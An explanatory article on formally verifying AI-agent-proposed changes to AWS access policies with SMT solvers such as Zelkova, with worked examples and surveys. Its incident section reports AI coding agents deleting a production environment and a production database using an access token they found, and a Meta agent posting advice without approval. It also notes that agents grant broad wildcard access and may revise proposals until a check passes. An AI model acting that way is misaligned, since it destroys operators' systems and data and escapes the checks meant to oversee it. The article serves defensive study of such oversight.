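# Formally checking permission changes proposed by AI agents before they take effect

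## Access policies and the changes that AI agents propose

Companies that run software in the cloud rent computers, storage and databases from a provider, and control who may use them with access policies. An access policy is a document of allow and deny statements that determine which requests succeed. Engineers have long written these policies by hand. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands and calling other software, now propose edits to them too, often while doing another job. For example, an agent told to repair a failing program may trace the failure to a missing permission and draft a policy change that grants it.

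Formal checking is one way to judge such an edit before it takes effect. A tool translates the old and changed policies into logic, and either proves that the change stays within a stated limit or produces an example of a request that exceeds it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, already runs this kind of analysis on its customers' storage policies. The AWS policy language, Identity and Access Management (IAM), is a good example of what such a tool has to check.

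### The parts of a policy

Anything that happens in AWS begins with a request. A principal (a user, a role or a service) attempts an action on a resource, in particular circumstances such as a time of day or a network address. A role is an identity that a program or a person takes on for a task. Here is a policy for a role called report-job, which a company named Acme uses to produce a nightly report:

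```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/reports/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The policy has one statement. Its effect is to allow, its action is reading a file from Amazon's storage service S3, and its resource is every file in the bucket acme-data whose name begins with reports/. The star is a wildcard that matches any sequence of characters.

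The policy has no principal and no condition. It names no principal because it belongs to a role, and the role is the principal. AWS's *Grammar of the IAM JSON policy language* forbids a principal in policies of this kind but requires one in policies attached to a resource, such as a bucket, because those must specify who gets access. A condition limits a statement to certain circumstances, such as requests from the company's own network, and is optional according to AWS's *IAM JSON policy element reference*. An author can also write NotAction in place of Action, so that the statement covers every action except those listed. An allow statement written this way grants actions that the author did not name.

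AWS refuses every request by default. A request succeeds only if at least one applicable statement allows it and none denies it. Within a single account, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account*, the allow can come from any policy that grants permissions for the request, and a deny in any of those policies overrides it.

AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes two ways a request can fail. An explicit deny means that a deny statement matched the request, and an implicit deny means that no statement matched. The requester is refused either way, but the difference matters when someone edits the policy. An implicit deny lasts only until someone adds an allow statement broad enough to cover the request. An explicit deny holds regardless of any added allow statements, until someone narrows or deletes the deny statement itself.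 A permission change therefore has to mean any edit that can alter which requests succeed, including the deletion of a deny statement, which can open up a great deal of access without adding an allow.

### A failing job and a broad repair

Suppose Acme's nightly report starts to include European figures, which are in the file acme-data/regional/eu.csv. No statement allows report-job to read that file, so AWS refuses the request and the job stops with an access error. An engineer tells an agent to fix the error, and the agent proposes changing the resource line from acme-data/reports/* to acme-data/*.

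The repair would let the job run that night, but it would also let report-job read everything under acme-data/payroll/. Acme never wrote a deny statement for the payroll files, so only the default refusal had been protecting them. New access means the requests that the changed policy allows and the old one did not. Here it covers the one file that the job needs and every other file in the bucket outside reports/.

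A narrower repair would have kept the old line and added a second one that names only eu.csv. Both repairs remove the error, so an agent that measures success by whether the job runs has no reason to prefer the narrower one. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a post on its security blog about coding agents, lists among the main risks that the code agents write can default to wildcard access policies if left unchecked. The post adds that most coding agents now come with safety mechanisms that make this less likely, but that these mechanisms are imperfect. People take the same shortcut, but less often in the same amount of time.

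### Four ways to judge the proposal

Acme could have a colleague review the change. The colleague would see one altered line with no mention of payroll, and to object, would have to remember or check what else is in the bucket. A good reviewer will do this, and can also ask questions that no tool can settle alone, such as whether the report should contain European figures at all. But according to AWS, a single agent can open dozens of change requests in an afternoon, and sending them all to a person invites what the post calls consent fatigue, in which reviewers approve by reflex.

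Pattern rules take much less work. Scanners such as Checkov and cfn-nag compare the text of a configuration with a list of known bad patterns, which can include wildcards in access policies, and they give the same answer every time. But wildcards are a poor measure of excessive access, because the harm depends on which requests succeed and the rules check only how the policy is written. A rule against every wildcard would reject `acme-data/reports/*`, which Acme wants. A rule that rejects only a resource line consisting of `*` alone would pass `acme-data/*`. Both rules would pass a proposal that names one payroll file in full, since it contains no wildcard, and both would miss the deletion of a deny statement.

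Testing checks for the harm more directly. Acme could keep a list of sample requests with the correct answer for each and run the changed policy against all of them. For example, report-job should be able to read eu.csv and a file in reports/, but not a payroll file. The payroll test catches the broad repair, but only if somebody thought to include it. The list can't cover every request, because there are about 141 trillion possible file names of just ten lower-case letters, even before counting variations in the action, the principal or the conditions. A policy can therefore pass every test and still give the wrong answer for a similar request that isn't on the list.

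A proof covers all requests at once, including those that nobody imagined. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver makes such a proof possible. It takes a logical formula with unknowns and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist. The formula should therefore describe the unwanted outcome. Acme's formula would describe a request by report-job to read a file whose name begins with payroll/, which the old policy refuses and the changed policy allows. For the broad repair, the solver immediately finds such a request, perhaps for a file called payroll/a. That request is a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the property under test. A person can read it, and an agent can use it to draft a better change.

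For the narrow repair the search fails, and it is easy to see why. Any file that the narrow policy allows has a name that begins with reports/ or is exactly regional/eu.csv. Either way the name starts with an r, and no name that starts with an r begins with payroll/. The solver reaches the same conclusion by rules of logic, without trying file names one after another. The answer then holds for every possible name, whether or not Acme has created the file yet. In a policy with thirty statements, several conditions and a few denies, nobody can see the answer by looking, and that is where the solver earns its keep. (It can also run out of time and return no answer, which a careful gate, the point where a proposal passes or stops, has to treat as a failure to prove anything.)

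*Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, a 2019 post on the company blog All Things Distributed, describes Zelkova, an internal AWS tool that translates policies into logic and checks them with SMT solvers. The post contrasts Zelkova's proofs with heuristics, pattern matching and simulation. S3 was already using Zelkova to label customers' buckets. It labeled a bucket public if the policy allowed at least one request from the public, and not public only if the policy denied all such requests, which no set of test requests could establish.

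People who build such tools want them to be sound, meaning that a check never reports a property as holding when it fails in the check's model. Soundness doesn't rule out false rejections. A check that rejected every proposal would be sound but useless, so a sound check also needs a reasonable rate of approval. Soundness is also limited to what the model includes. If the check reads the role's own policy but ignores a second policy on the bucket that gives report-job access, its proof about the first policy is correct, but report-job can still get to the payroll files. A solver also has no information about which files are sensitive, so someone at Acme had to write down that payroll was off limits before there was a property to prove.

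### Cases in which an agent's access did damage

Three incidents between December 2025 and April 2026 show the harm that excess access can do once agents are involved. In two, the agent used access that people had already granted too freely. In the third, a person made the harmful change on an agent's advice. None of the three exactly matches the Acme story, in which an agent rewrites a policy and somebody applies it.

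The most disputed case is an outage at AWS itself. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described the outage to the Financial Times. They said a customer-facing system went down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes and the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

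Amazon replied publicly that the interruption was brief and that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, the cost-viewing tool Cost Explorer, and Amazon said that no customer had inquired about it. The company traced the problem to a misconfigured role and said the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS entirely false.

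The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, which is a reason to check what a role permits before any person or agent uses it. A check on permission changes could have helped in December only if it had run earlier, when somebody gave the role overly broad permissions, and only if the intended limit had been written down.

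The second case has a fuller public record because Railway, the hosting service whose system carried out the deletion, wrote it up. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses, while working on a task in a staging environment, the copy of a system that engineers use for trials. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the incident to 24 April 2026. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion of a storage volume. Railway's web dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the programming interface that the agent called did not.

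Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, the widest scope on offer, when a token for one project would have been enough. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to more access than the work required. The scope was too broad in the same way as acme-data/*, though here a person chose it.

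In March 2026, wrong advice from an internal AI agent led to a data exposure at Meta, though the agent's own permissions played little part. An engineer used the agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and it posted its answer on a company forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours staff could access company and user data without authorisation, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Its spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had done nothing beyond answering a question, and that other checks by the engineer who acted on the answer would have prevented the exposure.

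Of the three cases, Meta's comes closest to an agent proposing a change that opened new access, and the person who was supposed to be the safeguard carried it out. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the chief executive of the AI safety company RAIDS AI said that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. Restricting the agent would not have stopped this, but checking the change itself might have, if the change went through a policy that a tool could read, because such a check gives the same result whoever makes the edit.

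### How often agents act without sign-off

Surveys from 2026 suggest that human approval is becoming less common, although they differ on how much. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), an October article for Help Net Security, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy per cent said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

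Darktrace, a security company, found more caution when it surveyed security professionals about their own operations centres. Only 14% let AI take some remedial actions independently, and 70% required human approval. The two surveys are compatible because a firm that has dropped the approval step for one minor task counts towards the first survey's 70%, even if it keeps a person in charge of everything its security team does.

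Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 enterprise IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reported that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed. Only 33% gave agents the least access that would do the job. According to Cequence, the rest relied on broad standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

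Cequence has a product to sell to the other two thirds, and the sample is small, so there is some doubt about the exact gap. Incident counts are more doubtful. Three in four organisations in Zorz's article had met an AI-related security issue "or warning sign" in the past year, but that category could include near misses, so the figure is better as a reason to investigate than as a measure of harm. The article's explanation for loose permissions is easier to believe. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio said that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that organisations put off restricting it until they understand it better, which rarely happens.

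## How a policy becomes a formula that a solver can decide

A solver works on formulas, so a program must translate a policy into logic before the solver can check it against a limit on an agent's access. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes how AWS's Zelkova turns an IAM policy into a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows.

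### From statements to one formula

In the formula, the variables p, a and r stand for a request's principal, action and resource, and other variables stand for circumstances such as the network address. When every variable has a value, the formula is true if the policy allows the request and false if it doesn't.

At the top level it restates the rule that AWS applies to live requests:

```
policy = (allow1 OR allow2 OR ...) AND NOT (deny1 OR deny2 OR ...)
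```

With no matching allow statement the first bracket is false, so the default refusal needs no term of its own. The order of the statements makes no difference. Each statement then has a formula of its own:

```
statement = (p is one of the listed principals)
        AND (a is one of the listed actions)
        AND (r is one of the listed resources)
        AND (every condition holds)
```

Listing another resource makes a statement match more requests, and adding another condition makes it match fewer. Matching fewer requests reduces access for an allow statement but increases it for a deny statement. An agent that adds a condition to a deny statement therefore lets more requests through, even though the change may look like a restriction.

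Conditions test keys, which are named facts about a request, such as the address it came from. Not every request carries every key. Zelkova therefore gives each key two variables, one for whether the key exists and one for its value:

```
condition = (the key exists)
        AND (its value passes the test for value1 OR value2 OR ...)
```

Take a statement that lets people list the files of a university bucket called cs240, but only from the university's private network within AWS and only in the folder grades/. Its formula is:

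```
a = "listBucket" AND r = "cs240"
AND networkExists AND network = "vpc-111bbb222"
AND prefixExists AND prefix begins with "grades/"
```

Every line is true when a user called bob asks to list grades/2018/final/ from that network. If bob tries again from a café, the request has no network key, so networkExists is false and the statement doesn't match.

### The exam and its answers

Backes and colleagues illustrate the method with two policies for a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder cs240/, but a deny statement stops students from reading the answers.

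```
X0: a = "getObject" AND p = "students" AND r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"
X1: a = "getObject" AND p = "tas"
    AND (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf" OR r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")
X:  X0 OR X1

Y0: a = "getObject" AND r begins with "cs240/"
Y1: a = "getObject" AND p = "students" AND r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
Y:  Y0 AND NOT Y1
```

To check whether Y allows everything that X allows, Zelkova has the solver look for a request that makes X true and Y false. No such request exists, which can be checked by hand. Every request that X allows is for a file in cs240/, so it makes Y0 true. Y could then refuse it only if Y1 were also true. Y1 is true only when a student asks to read the answers, and X lets students read only the exam. The solver therefore reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, or "unsat", which proves that Y is at least as permissive as X.

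In the other direction, the solver can find many requests that Y allows and X does not. Y allows students to read cs240/Class-Roster.pdf. It also allows a stranger to read the answers, because the deny statement applies only to students. Whoever wrote Y was probably thinking about students and the answer sheet, and made the whole folder public in the process.

### Wildcards, letter case and addresses

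A policy is mostly text, so its formula is mostly string tests. A resource line without a wildcard becomes an equality test, but one with a star wildcard takes more care to translate.

If a pattern has no more than two stars, Zelkova can express it by testing whether a string begins with, ends with or contains a given piece. Acme's `acme-data/reports/*` needs only the first test. The pattern `cs2*/*Exam` needs all three, because the string must begin with cs2, contain a slash and end with Exam. If the pieces at the start and end can overlap, Zelkova must also exclude the strings in which they do. For example, abc begins with ab and ends with bc, but it doesn't match `ab*bc`, which requires at least four characters. Zelkova therefore adds the condition that the string must not equal abc.

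These tests are not exact for patterns with three stars. For `a*b*c*d`, they would check that a string begins with a, contains b, contains c and ends with d. The string acbd passes even though its c comes before its b, because the tests don't check order. They also can't count characters, so they can't handle the question mark, IAM's wildcard for exactly one character. For these patterns, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a standard notation in which a dot stands for any one character and `.*` for any run of characters. For example, `cs???/Exam*` becomes `cs.../Exam.*`. Regular expressions capture such patterns exactly, but they are harder to solve.

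Some IAM operators treat "Uploads" and "uploads" as different, and others ignore case. If every test on a key ignores case, Zelkova converts the values to lower case. This doesn't work when a policy applies both kinds of test to the same key. Suppose one condition requires the key to equal "UpLoads" exactly and another requires it to equal "Uploads" in any mixture of cases. Converting only the second test would produce a formula in which the key must be both "UpLoads" and "uploads". The solver would find that no request can succeed, although a request with "UpLoads" would, and the check would miss real access. Zelkova therefore writes the second test as the regular expression `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`.

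Network addresses are numbers rather than text. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the range 11.22.33.0/24 covers every address with the same first 24 bits. Zelkova treats the address as a bit vector, a row of 32 ones and zeros, and applies a mask that sets the last eight to zero before it compares the result with the range:

```
11.22.33.0/24:  (address masked with FFFFFF00) = 0B162100
11.22.0.0/16:   (address masked with FFFF0000) = 0B160000
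```

The right-hand sides are the addresses in hexadecimal, where 0B is 11, 16 is 22 and 21 is 33. The solver can prove that any address that passes the /24 test also passes the /16 test, but some addresses pass only the /16 test. An agent that changes the 24 to 16 and drops the 33 lets in 256 times as many addresses.

### Keys that may be missing

IAM's operators differ in how they treat a request that lacks the key they test, and some of the worst mistakes in policies come from this. StringEquals fails if the key is missing, but StringEqualsIfExists passes, so its formula requires the right value only if the key exists. The prefix ForAllValues, which is meant for keys with several values, requires every value in the request to pass. The condition is therefore true when there are no values, because none can fail.

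Backes and colleagues show the consequences with two policies for a message queue. The first lets anybody send messages to the queue, but only if the source is a particular channel, mytopic. The second is identical except that it puts ForAllValues in front of the test. This change also admits anyone whose request names no source, so Zelkova correctly reports the queue as open to the world.

Negated tests follow yet another rule. According to AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, a test such as StringNotLike is true when the key is missing. And where a negated test lists several values, AWS's *Conditions with multiple context keys or values* specifies that the key must differ from all of them. The general condition formula from 2018 fits neither case. Consider a deny statement that refuses requests from outside two office networks. The general formula would read "outside the first network OR outside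 the second", which is true of every address, since no address is in both. A model built that way would treat the statement as blocking everybody and would overlook the access that people in the two offices really have. The right formula is:

```
(the key is missing) OR (key ≠ value1 AND key ≠ value2)
```

Zelkova presumably handles this correctly, since Backes and colleagues report that it supports every IAM operator, but anyone who rebuilds the tool from their paper alone could easily make a mistake here.

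### Hard in theory, fast in practice

The IAM language has no loops or arithmetic, and its conditions can't measure the length of a string. These limits keep every question about a policy decidable, meaning that some procedure will always reach an answer if it has enough time. But wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an exponential amount of time. No known method solves every case quickly.

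Suppose a program reads a candidate file name one character at a time and keeps track of its place in every pattern in the policy. Storing those places takes little memory. The difficulty is that each additional pattern multiplies the number of possible combinations of places. Ten patterns of twenty characters each have roughly ten trillion combinations, and in a bad case the program must work through a large share of them before it finds a suitable name or shows that none exists.

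Real policies rarely come near that. In 2018 Zelkova answered 99% of a random sample of one million questions in under 160 milliseconds each, including the time to read the policies and write out the result. It ran several solvers in parallel on each question and took the first answer, which nearly always came from Z3 or CVC4, two general-purpose SMT solvers. On a million questions with the answer unsat, Z3 finished first about 965,000 times and CVC4 about 35,000 times. The split was similar on a million questions for which a matching request existed, except that AWS's own solver, Z3Automata, finished first on 525.

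AWS built Z3Automata for those rare cases. It converts each regular expression into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string and ends in an accepting or rejecting state, so it can always settle questions purely about patterns. Z3 and CVC4 could not always do so. For example, neither could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because the first pattern requires everything in the second plus one more b.

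By 2022 AWS was running a billion solver queries a day, up from about a thousand five years earlier. The set of solvers has also changed. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) lists Z3, CVC4, its successor cvc5 and a newer program called NFA2SAT. The tool it describes answers questions about several policies at once. It finished 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds, with a median of 182 milliseconds. These questions are larger than the ones AWS timed in 2018, so the higher times don't mean the solvers have become slower.

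### When the solver gives no answer

In the 2018 design, Zelkova returned "unknown" if the solvers ran out of time or the policy contained something it could not handle. What happens next depends on the service that called Zelkova. S3's Block Public Access feature stops customers from accidentally making a bucket public, and *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019) describes it as based on Zelkova. If the analysis runs out of time, the feature treats the bucket as public and restricts access to it. This keeps the check sound but may lock out people who are entitled to the data. Some internet-connected devices depend on these checks, and AWS engineers have given the example of a smart lock that would no longer let its owner into the house.

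Changing the solver can have the same effect, even when nobody has edited a policy. When AWS set out to replace CVC4 with cvc5, its engineers compared the two on about 15,000 of the slower queries, with a limit of 30 seconds. cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 had not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The engineers fixed the cause of some of these timeouts, but still found CVC4 about twice as fast on many of the easier queries, so they added cvc5 and kept CVC4. They also found that cvc5 could time out after they shuffled the parts of a formula and renamed its variables, which doesn't change the formula's meaning.

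A timeout should be less of a problem when checking agents' proposals than it is at S3, because the old policy stays in force while a person reviews the new one. The agent can also reword its proposal and try again, which the shuffling experiment suggests will sometimes work.

The first solver to finish determines the result, so a bug in any one of them can produce a wrong answer, which would be worse than no answer. If a solver returns a request that supposedly breaks the rule, a program can check this by evaluating the policy on that request. If the solver reports that no such request exists, there is no request to test, and the only safeguard is for the solver to write out a proof that a separate program can verify. Better support for such proofs was one reason AWS wanted cvc5. These proofs matter a good deal for permission changes because a proposal is let through when the solver reports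 that no such request exists.

### Searching only up to a limit

An older approach avoids hard string problems by making them finite. Hughes and Bultan (2008), in *Automated Verification of Access Control Policies Using a SAT Solver*, analysed policies in XACML, a standard language for access rules. They limited how many values each part of a request could take, then translated the result into a formula with only true-or-false variables, which a SAT solver, a simpler relative of the SMT solver, can search. They checked 14 properties of three policies, including those of a conference-management system and a medical database. The solver took little time, and most of the running time went to reading and translating the policies.

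Backes and colleagues call this kind of analysis unsound, and by the usual definition they are right. Hughes and Bultan themselves explained that a search covering only strings of fewer than six characters can consider the action "vote" but never "getresult", so it misses a flaw in one of their examples. They hoped that most errors would show up in small cases, a conjecture that other researchers had confirmed for some data structures. They also pointed out that their analysis is sound when the real set of values is finite and fits within the limit.

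That hope is poorly suited to cloud storage, where names are long. The full AWS name of Acme's payroll folder, `arn:aws:s3:::acme-data/payroll/`, has 31 characters before any file name is added. A search limited to 30 characters would miss every payroll file that the agent's broad repair exposes, so the check would approve the repair.

*Solving String Constraints Using SAT*, by Lotz, Goel and colleagues, has since revived the idea in a sound form with NFA2SAT, the solver that AWS has added to its set. NFA2SAT also starts with short strings and a SAT solver. If it finds no solution, it works out which length limits caused the failure, raises them and searches again. The method is sound because a theorem gives a maximum length for the shortest solution. A search that passes that length without finding a solution proves that none exists.

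One example shows the method on a small scale. Two strings, x and y, must be equal, where x is an a followed by any number of b's and y begins with ab. There is no solution if the strings are limited to one character. The theorem shows that if any solution exists, there is one of at most two characters, so the solver raises the limit to two and finds x = y = ab. If it had found nothing at two, it could have stopped, because no solution would exist at any length.

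The guaranteed maximum can be extremely large, since it multiplies the sizes of the automata for all the strings involved and doubles for every requirement that two strings differ. In practice, the solver seldom has to reach it. Lotz and colleagues tested the solver on 29,599 problems with a limit of 20 minutes each. Running Z3 and NFA2SAT side by side left 20 problems unsolved and cut the total time from about 79 hours to 8. A later solver that builds on the method, described in *S2S* (Lotz, 2025), also handles string lengths and is competitive with Z3 and cvc5 on standard benchmarks.

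### The argument that IAM doesn't need proofs

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, Kaushik (2022) argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for IAM. Kaushik, an undergraduate researcher at UCLA, had built a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper. Kaushik still encouraged companies to adopt such tools, especially to check changes before deployment, but urged them to be realistic about what the formal part adds.

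If real policies are simple, a well-kept list of pattern rules might catch nearly everything that a solver does. AWS's own figures give this argument some support. Z3Automata finished first on only 525 of two million questions, and Backes and colleagues found that simple string tests were always enough to establish an unsat answer.

But simple policies can still be misleading. A post on AWS's security blog describes a bucket policy whose author wanted to keep out one principal but instead allowed everyone else, including anonymous users. If such a statement uses NotPrincipal, which means "everyone except" in IAM, its principal line has no star, so a rule that looks for one there would not flag it. Zelkova's formula requires only that the principal differ from one account number, so the solver can easily find an outsider who satisfies it.

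Pattern rules can't separate the safe version of the message queue policy from the unsafe one. A rule against opening a queue to all principals would reject both versions, while a rule that allows this when a condition restricts the source would pass both, including the one that is open to the world. The same mistake occurs with roles. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a condition that requires a role to carry the tag "infrastructure", in which ForAllValues lets in any role that has no such tag at all.

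Someone could write a rule for each of these cases, and good scanners grow this way. For example, a rule could flag ForAllValues wherever it appears on a key with a single value. But AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* recommends handling a missing key by adding a condition with the Null operator that requires the key to exist. A policy with that condition is safe, so the rule needs an exception. The formula doesn't, because "the key exists, and if it exists it has the right value" already means the same as a plain equality test. As rules and exceptions accumulate, they become a second account of what IAM policies mean, and nobody can say which cases it leaves out.

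None of these examples takes a difficult search, so Kaushik is partly right that a solver is more machinery than they need. The translation settles them, because it gives each operator its exact meaning and combines all the statements. Once a tool has that translation, the solver adds a fraction of a second. Agents also strengthen the case for using one. A person who writes a strange policy does so once, but an agent that keeps revising its proposal until the check passes may well end up with a policy that the rules overlooked.

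Kaushik's other objection is harder to answer. A verification is only as strong as its specification, and broad specifications are difficult to write as comparisons between two policies, which is how Zelkova expresses most questions. A better encoding would not help with either problem.

### Whether the formula matches the live service

Zelkova's proofs are about formulas, but a separate program, the AWS authorisation engine, decides whether to allow actual requests. If a formula and the engine give different results for some request, even a correct proof can be misleading about who has access.

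A formula could disagree with how the policy is actually evaluated in many places, so anyone who models the policy language has to get every such detail right. In *foranyvalue stringequalsifexists behaving unexpectedly*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, a user combined ForAnyValue with an IfExists operator and couldn't tell which applied first when the key was missing. The user expected IfExists to take priority, but AWS Support replied that ForAnyValue comes first, so the condition is always false.

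AWS found out how hard that is when it rebuilt its authorization engine, which handles about a billion requests a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project. The team wrote the new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so that they could prove it correct. They first had to write a precise specification of what the old engine did, working from its code and documentation.

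The specification includes a short definition of wildcard matching that is useful for checking Zelkova's begins-with and ends-with tests. It compares pattern and text from the left. An ordinary character must equal the next character of the text, and a question mark accepts any single character. At a star, the comparison can either drop the star and go on, or keep it and skip one character of the text. The text matches if some series of choices uses up both the pattern and the text. In the earlier example of `ab*bc` and the text `abc`, matching `a` and `b` leaves `*bc` in the pattern and only `c` in the text. Dropping the star leaves `bc` against `c`, which fails, and skipping the `c` leaves no text to match `bc`. So `abc` does not match, as Zelkova's special exception requires.

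Chakarov and colleagues then generated policies and requests, ran them through both the old engine and an early version of the specification, and found 13 differences. Later they ran the new engine alongside the old one on live traffic and found seven more mismatches. One arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates to keep the specification simple, assuming they could not matter, but in rare cases they did. Others involved unusual wildcards and the representation of Unicode text. After the team fixed them all, the engines agreed on 10<sup>15</sup> live requests, and AWS switched to the new engine in 2024.

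That comparison was between two engines and did not include Zelkova, but it does show that a model of IAM is likely to go wrong on dates, wildcards and text encoding. These all occur within single policies, which is the part of the language that Zelkova translates. Even a team with access to the source code missed some of the details until it tested on live traffic.

Barnett and colleagues ran the most direct published test of Zelkova against the engine. Their tool uses Zelkova's formulas for individual policies and adds a model of how AWS combines several of them. They ran about 1,500 test cases through the model, the live engine's code, and a program they wrote to follow AWS's public documentation word for word. The model and the engine agreed every time. The documentation differed from them in two unusual cases, and AWS corrected it.

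However, the tests varied only whether each policy allowed or denied a request, not how the policy was written to do so. Barnett and colleagues deliberately tested only how policies are combined, and for single policies they relied on Zelkova's earlier testing and its more than seven years in production. All 1,500 cases could therefore have missed a flaw in, say, how Zelkova reads a date with milliseconds. Cedar's designers have proved that the translation of this newer AWS policy language into logic is correct, but for IAM the assurance still comes from testing and long use.

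## Proving that a change grants no new access

A permission change grants no new access if the old policy already allowed every request that the changed policy allows. In logic, this is written New ⇒ Old ("New implies Old"), where New and Old are the formulas of the two policies. If the implication is valid, meaning true of every possible request, the changed policy is no more permissive than the old one. Backes and colleagues describe this comparison as Zelkova's fundamental mechanism.

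As with the two exam policies, the solver looks for a request that breaks the implication:

```
New AND NOT Old
```

The formula describes the new access itself, so if it has no solution, the change adds nothing.

### Acme's repairs under the check

The agent's broad repair changes one test in report-job's policy:

```
Old:  a = "s3:GetObject" AND r begins with "acme-data/reports/"
New:  a = "s3:GetObject" AND r begins with "acme-data/"

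New AND NOT Old:
      a = "s3:GetObject" AND r begins with "acme-data/"
      AND NOT (r begins with "acme-data/reports/")
```

A request to read acme-data/payroll/a satisfies the last formula, so the change fails the check. The solver could instead have returned acme-data/regional/eu.csv, because the formula isn't specific to payroll.

Suppose the agent tries again, keeping the old line and adding `acme-data/regional/*`. This opens much less access, but it still fails the check, and one counterexample is eu.csv, the file the job needs. Any edit to this policy that fixes the error must fail, because the job stopped when the old policy denied a request. The edit has to allow that request, so the request satisfies New AND NOT Old.

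The strict comparison is therefore useful for changes that shouldn't add any access, such as merging statements or removing permissions that a role no longer needs. For a change that is meant to grant access, someone at Acme must first decide on a ceiling policy, which sets the most access that a changed policy may grant. The ceiling replaces the old policy in the check, which becomes New ⇒ Ceiling. If Acme's ceiling lets report-job read `reports/*` and `regional/*`, the second repair passes and the broad one still fails.

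A ceiling can also allow everything except a few known dangers. In Backes and colleagues' example for the university bucket, one statement allows reads only from the university's private network, and a second allows all other actions from anywhere. A policy can exceed this ceiling only by allowing a read from outside the network, so any counterexample is the kind of request the administrators are worried about.

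AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* uses the same form to protect a group of sensitive roles. Its ceiling denies iam:PassRole for those roles only. This permission allows a user to hand a role to a service such as a virtual machine. A developer who could hand a powerful role to a machine might use the machine to do things the developer's own role forbids.

Acme could write a ceiling that allows everything except reading payroll files. The broad repair would fail the check, and the counterexample would have to be a request to read a payroll file. But the same ceiling would allow a change that let report-job delete every file in the bucket, because it doesn't forbid deletion. For a role with one narrow task, a ceiling that lists only what the role may do is safer.

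A ceiling causes trouble when the old policy already exceeds it. Suppose report-job can also read acme-data/archive/, which Acme left out of the ceiling, and the agent adds only eu.csv. The change fails against the old policy because of eu.csv, and against the ceiling because of the archive, which the agent didn't touch. What Acme really wants to know is whether any request is both new and above the ceiling:

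```
New AND NOT Old AND NOT Ceiling
```

A tool that compares only two documents can still run this check if Acme copies the statements of the old policy and the ceiling into a single reference policy. A deny statement from either one would then apply to both, so the check can wrongly reject a change but never wrongly pass one.

### The three checks that AWS sells

When Kaushik rebuilt Zelkova in 2022, some AWS customers had no direct way to compare their own policies. AWS began selling this comparison in November 2023 through Access Analyzer, its tool for finding and reducing excess access (*IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, 2023). Access Analyzer now has three custom policy checks.

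| Check | What the caller supplies | When it fails | Policies it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | The changed policy and a reference policy | The changed policy might allow a request that the reference policy does not | Identity and resource policies |
| CheckAccessNotGranted | One policy, with a list of actions, resources or both | The policy might allow something on the list | Identity and resource policies |
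| CheckNoPublicAccess | One policy and a type of resource | The policy might let the public in | Resource policies for 26 types of resource |

Identity policies attach to users, groups and roles. Resource policies attach to resources such as buckets, and include the trust policies that control who may assume a role.

The first check takes an existing policy and a new policy. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, the policy supplied as the existing one sets the upper limit on access. The check returns PASS or FAIL, with a short message and the number of the statement responsible. PASS means the new policy allows no new access, but FAIL means only that it might, because the tool also returns FAIL in the rare cases where it can't decide, as AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains.

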